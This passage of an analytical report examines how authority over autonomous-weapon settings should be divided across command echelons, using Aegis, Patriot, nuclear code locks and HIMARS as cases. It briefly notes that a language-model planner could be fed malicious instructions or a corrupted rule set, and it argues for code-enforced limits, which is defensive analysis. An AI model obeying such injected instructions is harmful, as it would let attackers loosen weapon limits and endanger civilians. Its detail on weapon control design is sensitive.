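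The software would apply a ceiling to every request, whereas in the design by Solanki and colleagues, a rule influences the plan only if the search module finds it. The module searches by similarity between words. In their example of an unknown vehicle at the west gate, it retrieves three rules, which concern inspecting vehicles, verifying identities and protecting restricted zones. It does not retrieve the rule against operator overrides, so the model writes its plan without that rule. Solanki and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker might corrupt the rule set or slip malicious instructions into a command. A language model could still be useful for turning a commander's sentence into a proposed setting, so long as ordinary code then compares the number with the ceiling and the model cannot change either the ceiling or the comparison.

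## Which settings should a field unit be able to change?

Every row of a permission table needs an owner, but the US supplemental measures identify one only for decisions that ROE already cover. They don't specify who should set a munition's search pattern or the confidence level required for its software to classify an object as a tank. The five groups used here are illustrative, though lawyers, military analysts and commentators have made proposals relevant to most of them.

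### Four tests

Four questions help determine who should be able to change a setting: how much harm a wrong value could do, whether anyone could undo that harm, who has the information to choose well, and how quickly the value has to change. Wrongly adding a class of target can kill many people, while a poor search pattern wastes a munition. Nobody can undo a strike, but a commander who closes an area by mistake can reopen it ten minutes later.

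The risk of large or permanent harm is a reason to let only a high echelon change a setting. Giving that authority to a lower echelon allows faster changes, and often better-informed ones, because the company commander knows where the patrols went last night. But some information is available only at higher echelons, such as the route of another brigade's helicopters or the state of a negotiation, and some is available only in a test laboratory.

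The tests often give conflicting results for a single setting, and then it usually helps to split the rights to change it. For example, a mistake in the outer boundary of a munition's search area could send the munition across a border, so a theatre commander should set that boundary. The smaller search area inside it depends on where friendly troops are that morning, so the company should draw it. Splitting the rights works less well when a setting is dangerous, urgent and dependent on local knowledge.

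A weapon's size or range is a poor guide to which echelon should control its settings. Boddens Hosang points out that "tactical" nuclear weapons are named for their yield and area of effect, though the decision to use one would certainly be made at the strategic level. He also expects ROE to become specific to each weapon. If so, a force would have to decide again for each weapon which settings a field unit may change, because a two-hour search limit has different implications for an anti-ship missile over open sea than for a munition over a market town.

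| Group | Example settings | Who may loosen the limit | What a field unit may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal limits | Hospitals on the no-strike list; learning after launch | No operational user | View them and add protected sites |
| National policy | Whether the weapon may attack people; permitted target classes | Government or defence ministry | Remove classes |
| Theatre limits | Outer search area; longest time without human contact; loosest weapons control status | Theatre or joint task force commander | Choose stricter values |
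| Tactical choices | Search box, launch time, number of munitions, order of priority | Brigade or battalion commander | Set them within the range |
| Technical tuning | Sensor calibration, image filters, navigation corrections | Responsible engineers, after testing | Pick a tested preset |

### Legal limits

No commander may order a breach of the law, but much of the law of armed conflict depends on judgements about circumstances, which are poorly suited to permanent settings. In the Lieber Institute's *Programming Systems Like Soldiers* (2022), Cooper, who teaches operational law at the Norwegian Defence University College, gives the example of bridges. A bridge may become a lawful target because enemy forces are about to cross it, while a bridge far from any fighting may not be one. Cooper would limit the weapon's authority to attack bridges to a set period and area. Somebody has to keep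 choosing those limits, so commanders should control the settings for bridges, which don't belong on a permanent legal list.

Hospitals fit the group better. A hospital can lose its protection in narrow circumstances, for instance if the enemy fires from it and ignores a warning, but the entry should stay locked for every operational user. A mistake would be terrible and permanent, and a faster edit would gain little because the warning takes time anyway. A force that believes the exception applies can have people decide and use a different weapon.

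Any function that lets a munition revise its own target profiles in flight should also be off, with no way to unlock it. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (International Committee of the Red Cross, 2026) argues that a weapon may be indiscriminate by nature if machine learning changes how it works once it is active, because the user can no longer predict or explain what it will attack.

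The same paper sets a standard that also applies to the other groups. The ICRC holds that a commander must make sure in advance that every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active. It considers this possible only if strict constraints limit the number of things that could happen. If a battalion uses its permission to extend a mission from 30 minutes to two hours, then on the ICRC's reasoning the earlier assessment is no longer enough, because it covered only the first 30 minutes. The software should therefore prompt for a new assessment after any widening, even one the unit is entitled to make.

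The most disputed setting is whether an autonomous weapon may attack people. In a working paper of August 2026, the ICRC recommended banning systems that target humans directly and restricting the rest to military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships. Cooper thinks tight ROE could make attacks on people lawful, for example by limiting them to individuals who are unambiguously attacking the force, but does not settle whether such attacks would be ethical. The ban is not yet law. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the November talks ended in a diluted agreement after opposition from the United States, Russia and others, and left open whether future measures would be binding. For now, each government decides its own policy, and one that agrees with the ICRC can reserve control of this setting to the national level.

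### National policy and theatre limits

Changing the target classes can cause serious harm that is hard to reverse, and is seldom urgent. Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College, suggests that the Pentagon could bar units from using autonomous weapons against people, or against wheeled vehicles that look like civilian ones. He also considers limiting the weapons to a short list of easily recognised targets, such as air defence systems and tracked vehicles, but rejects this because it would make the weapons less useful. He prefers to forbid particular actions and leave the rest to commanders.

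That amounts to default-allow, which suits target classes badly. In one of Deveraux's own scenarios, munitions monitor a road that the enemy needs for ammunition and fuel, and may attack if they detect three or more vehicles together or identify a fuel tanker. The rule is sensible on a road that only the enemy army uses, but aid agencies also drive in convoys, and on a shared road the munitions could attack them. It would be safer for the defence ministry to decide whether "convoy" may be a target class at all, and for the theatre commander to authorise it for a named road and a fixed number of hours.

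Theatre commanders would also decide how permissive a weapon may be in a given place. The American Mind's *Machines Under Command* proposes using the existing orders of hold, tight and free. The responsible commander would set the status, but the most permissive statuses would be available only where it is easy to tell targets from civilians. The article would accept *free* or *tight* in a declared conflict zone in the Taiwan Strait, where warships are large and civilian traffic is minimal. In downtown Tehran, where fighters and civilians share the streets, it would require *hold*, with a human authorising each attack.

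Crews already know these three orders, and each status has a commander who is responsible for it. But the article does not specify who certifies that an environment is simple. If the commander who wants *weapons free* also certifies the environment, the limit does little to restrain that commander. Under the four tests, the theatre headquarters should decide, because it can see shipping and refugee movements beyond one unit's sector, while the unit should keep the power to move towards *hold*. The certification should also expire. Merchant ships use the Taiwan Strait heavily in peacetime, so it becomes a simple environment only once they have left, and they may come back.

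*Weapons free* needs a further restriction when a machine applies it. The order permits fire at anything not positively identified as friendly, which would include a neutral freighter. The article's example avoids this problem by assuming that the weapon searches only for warships with a certain signature, and a permission table would need a separate row for that assumption.

### Tactical choices

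Deveraux's main worry is that senior officials will keep too much of the authority to release these weapons. Letting only the Secretary or a combatant commander release them would be easy, he writes, but it would "turn a tactical tool into a strategic weapon" and units would rarely use them. He would vary release authority by theatre and type of weapon, as the US Army does for its long-range tactical missiles and remotely scattered mines. A joint task force or division would control the most controversial systems, which operate deep in enemy territory. Brigades or even battalions could release less controversial ones.

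Deveraux argues from experience with other munitions and does not measure how many missions would be lost if release authority were held at a higher level. The argument also concerns permission to launch, which is a broader decision than permission to edit. A division might authorize a launch but let the battalion set the munition's search box, or a battalion might have authority to launch a munition but not to change its target classes.

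Deveraux proposes a planning checklist that comes closer to a list of settings. Staffs would have to specify flight paths, engagement areas and how long the weapon may operate without human contact. They would also narrow the target list for each phase, as artillery staffs already do when they match targets to munitions. Most of these entries pass the tests for a field unit. The unit has the best information about its own sector, the values change from hour to hour, and if a higher echelon has set the outer limits, an ordinary mistake will probably only waste a munition or miss a target. The exception is time without human contact, because an error there can leave an armed weapon searching after the situation has changed. The theatre should therefore set the maximum time, even though the battalion picks the value.

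In another of his scenarios, a swarm of small drones hovers over a unit and flies into any enemy drone or aircraft that approaches. Several echelons restrict where the swarm may fly, and they can set a separate zone where it may scan and attack. An operator supervises the swarm with a tablet. If the enemy is about to overrun the unit, the commander on the spot may release the operator to fight, leaving the swarm unsupervised. Speed and local knowledge both favour giving the commander that choice, but an unsupervised swarm could hit a friendly helicopter. A brigade could reduce the risk by approving the unsupervised mode in advance, only for a layer of air that it has closed to its own aircraft. The company commander would then decide when to start the mode.

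### Technical tuning

Seniority does little to prepare an officer to change technical settings, such as the calibration of an infrared sensor. In the Lieber Institute's *Lawfully Using Autonomous Weapon Technologies* (2024), Kwik, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, explains that an experienced commander can judge when a rocket launcher would endanger civilians, but can't know from experience that a reflection from a stained-glass window will make a normally reliable weapon misfire. Kwik therefore assigns testing, legal review and accuracy figures to the state, and decisions about a particular attack to the commander.

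Kwik links the two with an "Intended Operational Environment", a description of the conditions for which programmers designed the weapon and reviewers tested it. His example covers towns and suburbs of medium to low density, regular enemy forces, daylight and no extreme weather. Commanders can rely on the legal review as long as they use the weapon within those conditions. The conditions would make a good outer limit for the whole table, because nobody knows the weapon's error rate outside them. Recalibrating a sensor can take the weapon outside the tested conditions even if the unit doesn't move it.

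The objection is that enemies adapt faster than laboratories do. If the enemy covers its tanks with netting, a unit will want a fix before the next review board meets. Engineers could supply tested presets for snow, dust or woodland and let the unit choose among them. Presets only cover conditions somebody foresaw, so in any others the unit has to send its data back and use other weapons in the meantime.

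A useful test for technical tuning is whether changing the setting would alter which objects the weapon attacks. Adjusting a filter that steadies the operator's picture would not, but many settings in an engineer's menu would, and changing those requires a commander as well as an engineer.

### The confidence threshold

A recognition-confidence threshold is the minimum confidence at which a munition may attack. Changing it changes who gets attacked, even though it looks like the most technical of the settings. That is why reports that forces lowered such thresholds in Gaza drew so much attention.

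Robotics research shows what kind of decision the number contains. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) considers a robot that acts when its uncertainty is low and otherwise defers to a fallback, such as a human. The best cut-off τ is the one that minimises the expected cost

J(τ) = C_err × Risk(τ) × Cov(τ) + C_def × (1 − Cov(τ)).

Cov is the share of cases in which the robot acts, and Risk is the share of those actions that are wrong. C_err is the penalty for an error, and C_def is the penalty for deferring. The researchers varied the ratio of C_err to C_def from 0.5 to 20. At low ratios the best cut-off was 1.0, which means acting on every prediction. At a ratio of 20 it fell to 0.236, which means deferring often. The robot's predictions were the same throughout, so the best cut-off changed only because the ratio did.

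The same reasoning applies to the fictional munition. If its confidence p is accurate, an attack has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_err, and holding fire costs C_def. Attacking is the cheaper option only when

p > 1 − C_def / C_err.

If a wrong attack is 20 times as bad as a missed one, the threshold is 95 per cent. If it is five times as bad, the threshold is 80 per cent. A technician who moves the setting from 95 to 80 to "improve detection" has made a judgement about the value of civilian lives, perhaps without noticing. The formula is crude for war because, as *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* acknowledges, it gives deferral a fixed penalty and ignores what may go wrong afterwards. Holding fire may do no harm on one day and lose a whole convoy on another.

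The law does not set a certainty threshold either. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, compares how much certainty countries require of an attacker. Norway asks whether a lawful target is more likely than not, France and Spain want reasonable certainty, and the United Kingdom gives a potential target the benefit of the doubt only where doubt is substantial. The United States requires an honest belief held in good faith, which excludes mere speculation. Sari thinks looking for a fixed threshold is misguided, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage and the danger of a mistake. Deveraux similarly would demand high certainty in a preplanned area where civilians might be present, and less when the enemy is overrunning a position.

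Location also matters because the share of attacks that are mistaken depends on how many civilian vehicles are present for each tank. Suppose that at a given threshold the munition recognises 90 per cent of tanks and mistakes 1 per cent of other vehicles for tanks. In a desert with 100 tanks and 10 lorries, it would pick out about 90 tanks and probably no lorries. Around a town with 10 tanks and 900 civilian vehicles, the same software at the same threshold would pick out about 9 tanks and 9 civilian vehicles, so about half its attacks would be wrong. The engineers who measure these error rates in a laboratory cannot know how many civilian vehicles will be in the area where the munition is used.

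Someone therefore has to decide whether even a small error rate is acceptable. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) describes a hypothetical weapon whose ROE allow it to act only if it can positively distinguish targets from non-targets with high confidence. Its detector for non-combatants has a recall of 92 per cent, so on average it misses 8 of every 100 non-combatants. Whoever issued the ROE should decide whether that counts as "high confidence".

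Sari adds that the technical and legal parts of the task are hard to separate. A machine that gathers sensor data and matches it to a stored profile carries out part of the attacker's legal duty to verify the target. With the Harpy, an Israeli munition that homes in on radar emissions, humans set the required level of certainty before launch. The emissions it detects are also what make the radar a target. Other weapons recognise objects by learned visual features that are only proxies for the legally relevant ones, so a 95 per cent match with pictures of tanks does not establish that the crew is still fighting.

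Responsibility for the threshold should therefore be shared. Engineers would publish the error rates at each value for each tested environment. A theatre commander, within national policy, would set the minimum for each area and class of target. The unit could raise the threshold but not go below the minimum. For a position about to fall, the theatre commander could approve a lower minimum in advance for a narrow situation, such as armoured vehicles within 500 metres of the unit's own trenches. The person under fire would lose some flexibility, which is a real disadvantage, but that person also has the least opportunity to check how often the weapon mistakes tractors for targets.

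### When permitted settings add up to a forbidden result

A strike can exceed a withheld limit even if the lock on every individual setting holds. Existing practice for human-approved strikes addresses this by assessing the expected result. Cooper explains that collateral damage estimation measures the distance from the target, and from the area the weapon will affect, to the nearest civilians or civilian objects. The shorter the distance, the more senior the commander who must approve the strike. The estimate also uses the ammunition's known effects radius.

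Suppose a battalion may choose between two warheads and strike as close as 50 metres to a school at any hour, but only the brigade may approve a strike with more than one expected civilian casualty. A simple estimate of expected casualties multiplies the number of people in the school by the chance that each is harmed. Real estimation is more elaborate, and these figures are invented.

| Warhead and distance | Chance of harm to each person | Expected casualties at night (4 people) | Expected casualties by day (40 people) |
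|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 100 metres | 0.1% | 0.004 | 0.04 |
| Small, 50 metres | 1% | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| Large, 100 metres | 1% | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| Large, 50 metres | 5% | 0.2 | 2 |

Only the large warhead at 50 metres by day exceeds the limit, and the battalion has permission for each of those three choices. To prevent that combination with separate locks, the brigade would have to ban the large warhead, the shorter distance or daytime strikes altogether. Each ban would also rule out three combinations that are well within the limit.

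It would be better to put the lock on the computed result. The battalion could choose any combination whose estimate stays at or below one, and the software would send the remaining case to the brigade. It could also show the operator how to lower the estimate, such as by waiting for nightfall or switching to the small warhead. But the inputs would then be as sensitive as the limit. Someone could lower the estimate to 0.5 without changing the warhead setting by editing the school's recorded daytime population from 40 to 10, so the population data and the damage model need owners outside the unit that wants the strike.

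An autonomous weapon makes the calculation harder because nobody knows the exact target at launch. Sari argues that an attacker cannot properly assess civilian harm against military advantage until the weapon has chosen a specific target. He sees three ways to proceed:

- The weapon can send its sensor data to a human who makes the assessment, which slows the attack and needs a working link.
- The software can make the assessment itself, which Sari considers beyond current AI because the judgement depends so much on context and values.
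- The weapon can break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which demands less of the technology but rules out many missions.

Cooper favours the last approach. She would program the weapon to attack only if expected civilian harm is zero or very low, and to cancel if unidentified people appear within the effects radius. Sari notes that avoiding all civilian objects would be harder than avoiding people, since a weapon in a town is nearly always close to somebody's house or car.

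A lock on the result could use two checks. Before launch, the software would calculate the worst case over the whole area and period. If the mission runs from 07:30 to 09:30 and a school in the area fills at 08:30, the software must assume that 40 people are there, and the battalion would have to end the mission earlier or exclude the streets around the school. Just before a strike, the munition would check again for people nobody had expected, such as a crowd at a football match. This second check could cancel the strike but could not authorise anything the first had refused.

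Changing the target also changes the estimate. The SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb with automatic target recognition, normally attacks a target that the operator has assigned. According to its manufacturer, Rafael, the user's policy and ROE determine whether the bomb may attack something else if it cannot find that target. An estimate for a gun in a field doesn't cover a second gun beside a clinic. A unit should not be able to switch on secondary targets unless the worst-case calculation includes every place where one might be.

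Area and time interact in a similar way. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) describes the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, a US munition designed to hunt for hidden missile launchers. It could fly 70 miles and then search 62 square miles, or a larger area if the target was closer, because it arrived with more fuel. Choosing a launch point for tactical reasons therefore also changed how much ground the munition could search. Tests went well, but the Pentagon never fielded it. According to Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, Pentagon leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially as the search area or mission length grew.

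Expected casualties also add up across strikes. Ten munitions with 0.4 expected casualties each would all pass a per-strike limit of one, but together they would be expected to cause four. A headquarters that wants to limit the total would need a second limit for each mission or day, and the software would have to add up expected casualties across every unit sharing that limit. The ICRC asks for limits on the scale of use, as well as on area and duration, though it does not express the limits on scale as a running total.

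A limit on expected harm covers only half of the legal test of proportionality, which compares that harm with the military advantage. A strike with 0.4 expected casualties falls within the locked limit whether its target is a rocket launcher or an empty lorry, but a commander may still have to refuse the strike on the lorry.

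## What do weapons already in service show about settings reserved to higher command?

Several weapons in service already have settings that control the authority to fire. The US Navy's Aegis system and the US Army's Patriot, both in use since the 1980s, can shoot down aircraft and missiles without a person approving every shot. Many US nuclear weapons need a code that the unit holding them does not have. The United States also reportedly altered the rocket launchers it sent to Ukraine so that they could not fire long-range missiles. The history of these weapons shows how reserved settings fail and why people want to change them, although none of the weapons has a table of permissions for each level of command.

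### Aegis doctrine statements

Aegis connects a warship's radar to its weapons. According to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021), the radar can track more than 100 targets at once, far more than the people on watch can study one by one. The crew therefore writes if-then rules, called doctrine statements, and loads them into the ship's computer. Montgomery (2019), in *Trust in the Machine*, writes that a statement can test a contact's position, altitude, course, speed and identity, whether it is in the air, on the surface or underwater, and how it answers an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal to which friendly aircraft reply automatically.

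An invented example would be: if a contact is in the air, is heading for the ship at more than 600 knots below 100 metres, and does not answer the IFF query, then engage it. What "engage" means depends on the setting. Scharre (2018), in *Army of None*, describes four:

- In manual, a person carries out each engagement directly.
- In Semi-Auto, the computer works out part of the firing solution and a person decides whether to fire.
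- In Auto SM, the computer does more of the work, but a person must still act before a missile leaves.
- In Auto-Special, the ship fires at anything that meets the statement's conditions unless someone stops it.

A crew can use different settings for different threats at the same time, such as Auto SM for aircraft and Auto-Special for cruise missiles, which give less warning.

A board of the ship's officers and senior enlisted sailors starts writing the statements months before a deployment, using intelligence about the region. The captain approves them, and only the captain may activate them. The captain can delegate activation to the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons during a watch, but must do so in writing. These roles nearly match the separate rights to propose, set and delegate in a permission table. However, the rule Scharre describes relies on written orders,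 and he mentions no password that would stop another officer from activating a statement.

The physical inhibit is a keyed control called the Fire Inhibit Switch. With the key removed or turned to red, no voltage can reach the launchers, whatever the doctrine statements tell the computer to do. When the crew arrives in a new region, it runs its statements with the key at red to see whether anything there would trigger them. Scharre watched a simulated engagement in which the crew activated Auto-Special but kept the key at red. When the captain ordered the key turned to green, the missiles launched within a few seconds, and the tactical action officer immediately turned the key back to red.

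A switch of this kind can still fail as a safeguard if someone gives the wrong reason for turning it. Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Missile Firing Mishap* describes an accident with a different missile system. One operator assured another that an order was "real world" without checking with the officers in charge. About a minute later, a sailor went to the launcher to set its inhibit switches to "arm".

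Higher commanders can also decide how close to firing a ship should be, while the captain chooses the detailed settings. FAS's *Weapon Posture 1*, a Navy training slide, describes a posture in which the crew has installed the firing devices and the ship's command may choose automatic engagement. The slide reserves this posture for exercise firings or for when operational commanders direct it.

Local knowledge is a good reason to leave those details to the captain. CIMSEC, a maritime security website, explains that air and sea temperature, humidity, wind and waves all affect how radar energy travels, and therefore which missile doctrine suits the day. A fleet headquarters on another continent would struggle to keep up with these conditions as they change.

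The main objection to the Navy's caution is that it may make a ship's response too slow. Montgomery imagines a destroyer sailing past a disputed reef with its inhibit switch off when supersonic missiles appear less than five seconds from impact. The restriction prevents the crew from using the one mode that might save them. Montgomery also interviewed Aegis operators and found that many of their doubts about automatic engagement came from not understanding how the doctrine statements interact. A crew may not know what its statements will do in combination, even if each one is sensible.

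### When the right person makes the wrong decision

In both of the best-known Aegis mistakes, the captain had the authority to fire and used it. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian speedboats, and the captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing that the aircraft might be a threat. The ship's computer had correctly recorded a climbing aircraft with a civilian IFF signal, but the crew reported a hostile fighter. Montgomery notes that the captain of a frigate 18 nautical miles away, which had an older radar, correctly concluded that the aircraft was no threat.

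When Scharre wrote in 2018, nothing similar had happened on an Aegis ship since. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 fighter returning to its carrier, the USS Harry S. Truman. The crew ejected and survived. According to The Washington Times (2025), a new watch team had just taken over on the cruiser and did not know that its IFF system had malfunctioned, so the returning jets appeared as unknown contacts. The Gettysburg also fired at a second jet, but that missile deactivated before impact. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the cruiser targeted a third jet without firing.

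The investigators concluded that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that the team could not help restore it. According to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*, they also found the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". The Navy release reproduced by Seawaves also lists a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the carrier's strike group.

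A lock that checked only rank would have let both captains fire. A lock that also checked the equipment might have worked better on the Gettysburg. For example, while the IFF system was faulty, the software could have required the strike group's consent before the cruiser fired at an unknown aircraft near the carrier. This would have been a drawback if the aircraft had been hostile, but it would at least have made the fault hard to overlook during a change of watch.

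### Patriot's two modes

Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system. Each battery has a radar, a control station and launchers, and a battalion headquarters directs several batteries. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with the system as an engineering psychologist. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot does not fire until an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Operators have few ways to influence what happens between those extremes, and Hawley calls the automatic feature "mostly an all-or-none operating mode".

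The logic behind Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a US system of the early 1970s designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Very little else flies there, and a nuclear attack would justify a high tolerance for error. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly.

When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic because Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles moved too fast for semi-automatic operation. There were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army left the war confident in the system. Hawley warned of future problems in a 1992 paper, with little effect. Because the 1984 restriction existed only in guidance, crews could use automatic mode without anyone having to unlock it.

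### The Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The battery's computer had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions, and its symbol on the screen showed it heading directly for the battery. The aircraft did not answer the identification friend or foe (IFF) query, probably because its IFF equipment had lost power without warning the aircrew. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

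The US-led air headquarters in Saudi Arabia had tactical control of all air defence, but the ROE let a battery defend itself without asking. The battery could therefore fire whenever its computer classified an object as an approaching missile. A badly chosen technical setting widened this authority. The inquiry found that the computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were much too broad, because they covered many types available worldwide instead of reflecting the known threat from Iraq.

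Two other problems made the mistake more likely. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. They had also not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. According to the inquiry, the missing connection might have made the codes harder to obtain.

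DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the US inquiry instead attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's IFF failure and found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and ROE. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had obeyed the rules, but it counted the rules among the causes. On that account, nobody violated the restriction, because it allowed an exception that depended on how the aircraft was classified, and the classification was wrong.

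### The F/A-18

After Patriot shot down a Tornado, commanders wanted an extra check before it fired again. Batteries put their launchers on standby, so the rest of the system could stay in automatic mode but could not launch. Early in April, under this arrangement, Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

According to Hawley's reconstruction, electromagnetic interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which the director either did not know or had forgotten, and the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. With no ballistic missile there, the interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18 instead.

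The effect of the order depended on a setting at another level of command:

| Battery mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers at ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | Launch only if an operator authorises it |
| Automatic | No launch | Launch unless an operator stops it |

In semi-automatic mode, the director's order would only have made the system ready to fire, as the director intended. In automatic mode, standby was the only thing preventing a launch, so the order to get ready caused one. This shootdown is therefore a clear example of a procedural restriction failing because of another setting. The Tornado shootdown is a weaker example because the battery was already allowed to fire in self-defence.

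An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted because the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged. According to Montgomery's summary, a 2005 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed poor identification friend or foe (IFF) performance, the lack of a shared air picture, and the way Patriot's tactics, procedures and software had been adapted for Iraq. These explanations are compatible with Hawley's, but they call for different repairs. Better IFF would reduce false alarms, while a change to the controls would stop an order to prepare from causing a launch.

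The control problem looks fairly easy to fix in software. When battalion orders launchers to ready, the system could show each battery's mode and block the change for any battery in automatic until someone with authority to fire confirms it. It could also separate "ready" from "free to fire", so that preparing a launcher never authorises it to fire.

Aegis has much the same hazard because turning its key to green in Auto-Special can launch a missile at once. But on a ship, the captain controls both the doctrine and the key, and the people operating them work in one room. With Patriot, the batteries set the mode while the battalion gave the order, and a second safeguard protects much less if the person releasing it cannot see the state of the first.

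### Withholding everything

The Air Force, which had operational control over Patriot units, responded by withdrawing their authority to engage without specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that there was often too little time to request approval against a ballistic missile, so the decision effectively removed Patriot from combat. Patriot launched no more missiles in that campaign, and luckily no more ballistic missiles arrived. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

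That decision fits poorly with the current SROE principle that no higher commander can withhold unit self-defence. Perhaps a unit keeps the right to defend itself but loses permission to use a particular weapon to do so. This distinction might make little difference to a battery whose only effective defence is Patriot.

A narrower restriction would have been hard to write, because a lock on target classes depends on the software to classify targets correctly. If the Air Force had barred Patriot from firing at aircraft but left it free to fire at missiles, that would not have saved either crew. The computer had labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile and had produced a false ballistic missile where the F/A-18 was flying.

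Heavy air traffic made the errors more likely. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the first 30 days of the war, during which Patriot engaged nine tactical ballistic missiles. Hawley counts 11 engagements in all, two of them against friendly aircraft. According to Work, Patriot and Aegis can both return quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby. In Kuwait and Iraq they nearly always were, so human control would have had to be the norm and automatic mode the exception.

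### Codes on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock built into a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code. Higher authority keeps the code and releases it with permission to use the weapon, so a local commander who decides to act alone cannot arm the weapon. Engineers place the lock deep inside the weapon so that trying to bypass it should leave the weapon unusable. Later versions accept different codes for different groups of weapons and shut down after too many wrong guesses.

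The United States developed these locks because its weapons were kept on other countries' bases. In 1960 members of a congressional committee toured NATO sites and found allied aircraft carrying American nuclear bombs, with little more than an American sentry to prevent an unauthorised take-off. In June 1962 President Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, ordering the locks for nuclear weapons assigned to NATO.

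Many commanders disliked the idea of code locks on nuclear weapons. A nuclear attack could destroy headquarters and communications within minutes, and the weapons would be unusable if the code never arrived. Some officers also took the locks as a sign of distrust. US ballistic missile submarines operated without the locks throughout the Cold War, partly because a message might not reach a submerged boat. They relied instead on procedures that required several crew members to act together.

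In a well-known account of what the resistance led to, Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set the missiles' unlock codes to eight zeros and kept them there until 1977 so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. The Minuteman lock was also part of the launch system, not a permissive action link in the warhead. If Blair was right, the organisation that controlled the code had made a working lock pointless.

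Nuclear weapons suit this kind of lock unusually well. There are few of them compared with shells or drones, nobody has used one in war since 1945, and the decision already belongs to the head of government. There is usually time to ask for permission, though commanders worried about cases where there would not be. The lock also only has to register whether permission has been given, while the fictional loitering munition has a search area, a timer, a list of targets and a confidence threshold. A battalion might change several of these in a single morning, and sending a presidential-style code for each change would be impractical.

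The cryptographic part of the design transfers best. A munition could reject any message raising its ceiling unless the message carried a digital signature from the headquarters that controls that ceiling. The battalion could copy the message or relay it by radio, but could not create a valid one itself.

### Launchers sent to Ukraine

The United States began sending Ukraine HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket launcher, in June 2022. The launcher can fire guided rockets with a range of about 80 kilometres or the Army Tactical Missile System (ATACMS), whose longest-range versions reach about 300. In December 2022 the Wall Street Journal, citing US officials, reported that the Pentagon had secretly modified Ukraine's launchers so that they could not fire long-range missiles, to reduce the risk of a wider war with Russia. The report is plausible, but the public does not know how the lock worked because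 the Pentagon would not discuss how it had configured the launchers.

The reported lock restricted the type of missile, which is only a rough substitute for restricting the target. A launcher close to the border could still hit Russia with shorter-range rockets, and Washington relied on Ukrainian assurances to prevent that. Ukraine fired US-supplied ATACMS in October 2023, so by then Washington had presumably removed the modification or provided launchers without it.

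The argument then moved from which weapons Ukraine could fire to where it could fire them. President Biden allowed ATACMS strikes inside Russia in November 2024. In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Pentagon had been blocking such strikes for months through a review process designed by Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had the final say. The review reportedly extended to Storm Shadow, a British cruise missile, because Ukraine used American targeting data for it.

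In October 2025 the newspaper reported that authority to support these strikes had passed from Hegseth to General Alexus Grynkewich, the senior US commander in Europe, and that Ukraine had since used Storm Shadow against a factory in Bryansk. President Trump called the report fake news and said the United States had nothing to do with the missiles. The following month Ukraine announced it had fired ATACMS into Russia.

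If the reports are right, the authority moved down one level, from a cabinet secretary to a theatre commander, and the range of permitted strikes grew soon afterwards. This required no change to the missiles, because Washington now controlled strikes by supplying or withholding targeting data. Compared with modifying launchers, this method had the advantages that Washington could change permissions within hours and could restrict weapons that another country had supplied. However, Ukraine could get round it by finding targets with its own intelligence or by building its own missiles.

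### How the locks compare

| Case | What someone restricted | Who held the authority | Means | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | Automatic engagement and launch | Ship's captain | Written orders and a keyed switch | Captains fired on false information |
| Patriot, after the Tornado | Launch in automatic mode | Battalion for the launchers | Order to keep launchers on standby | "Ready" meant "fire" because of the batteries' mode |
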